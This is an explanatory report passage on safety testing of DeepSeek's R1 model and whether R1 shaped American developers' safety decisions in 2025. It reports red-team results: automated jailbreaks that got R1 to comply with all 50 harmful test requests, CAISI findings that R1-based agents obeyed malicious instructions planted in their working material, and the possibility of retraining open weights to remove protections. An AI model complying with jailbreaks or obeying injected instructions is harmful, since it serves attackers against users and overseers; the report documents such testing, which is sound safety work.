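DeepSeek published no safety tests with R1 in January 2025, so others ran their own. Within two weeks, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested it with 50 harmful requests from a standard collection, using an automated method to get around its refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
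| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

R1 was clearly easier to misuse than o1-preview, its closest American equivalent in the test. The difference from Llama could be chance. A model that gives in 96% of the time would give in to all 50 requests with a probability of

0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13.

CAISI reached a similar conclusion in September 2025 after testing the May 2025 update of R1. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with. Cisco's earlier test, which had no such political background, had produced similar results.

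DeepSeek described its own safety tests in the Nature paper that same month, after the journal's reviewers had asked for more detail. It rated R1 as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o had complied with 86% of the requests in Cisco's test, which partly reconciles DeepSeek's rating with Cisco's result. DeepSeek found that R1 was considerably safer with the filter used on the company's own service, but people who download the weights must supply their own. The company acknowledged that these users could also retrain R1 to remove its remaining protections.

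### DeepSeek or other American companies?

Competition among American companies explains the shorter tests and looser commitments better than R1 does. Between February and May 2025, xAI released Grok 3, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta released Llama 4, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. These models could all take customers from OpenAI, including companies that would never send their data to China. The strongest American competitors were probably also closer to OpenAI in capability than any Chinese developer was, which left OpenAI less time to pause.

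R1 may have added to this pressure without leaving evidence in public documents. Altman said after its release that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than before, and developers do not publish their discussions of test schedules. It is therefore less certain whether R1 affected OpenAI's testing time than whether it affected Google's pledge or Anthropic's pause commitment, for which other explanations are well documented.

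| Decision | Date | Reason the developer gave | Verdict on R1's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter safety tests at OpenAI | Reported April 2025 | More efficient, automated tests | Unaffected |
| OpenAI's clause about other developers | 15 April 2025 | Other developers in general | Unaffected |
| End of Google's weapons and surveillance pledge | 4 February 2025 | "Global competition" and democratic leadership | Unaffected |
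| Late or missing safety reports | February to May 2025 | Limited, experimental or minor releases | Unaffected, except perhaps for Deep Research |
| Narrower security standard at Anthropic | 14 May 2025 | Little danger from theft by employees | Unaffected |
| End of Anthropic's pause commitment | 24 February 2026 | Competitors in general, unclear tests and politics | Unaffected |
| Tests and rating of o3-mini | December 2024 to January 2025 | OpenAI's existing safety policy | Unaffected |
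| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Unaffected |
| Misuse tests of gpt-oss | Summer 2025 | OpenAI could not recall the weights | Hastened, along with the release itself |
| Outside tests of R1 | From January 2025 | R1's sudden popularity | Initiated |
| DeepSeek's publication of its own safety tests | September 2025 | Questions from Nature's reviewers | Initiated |
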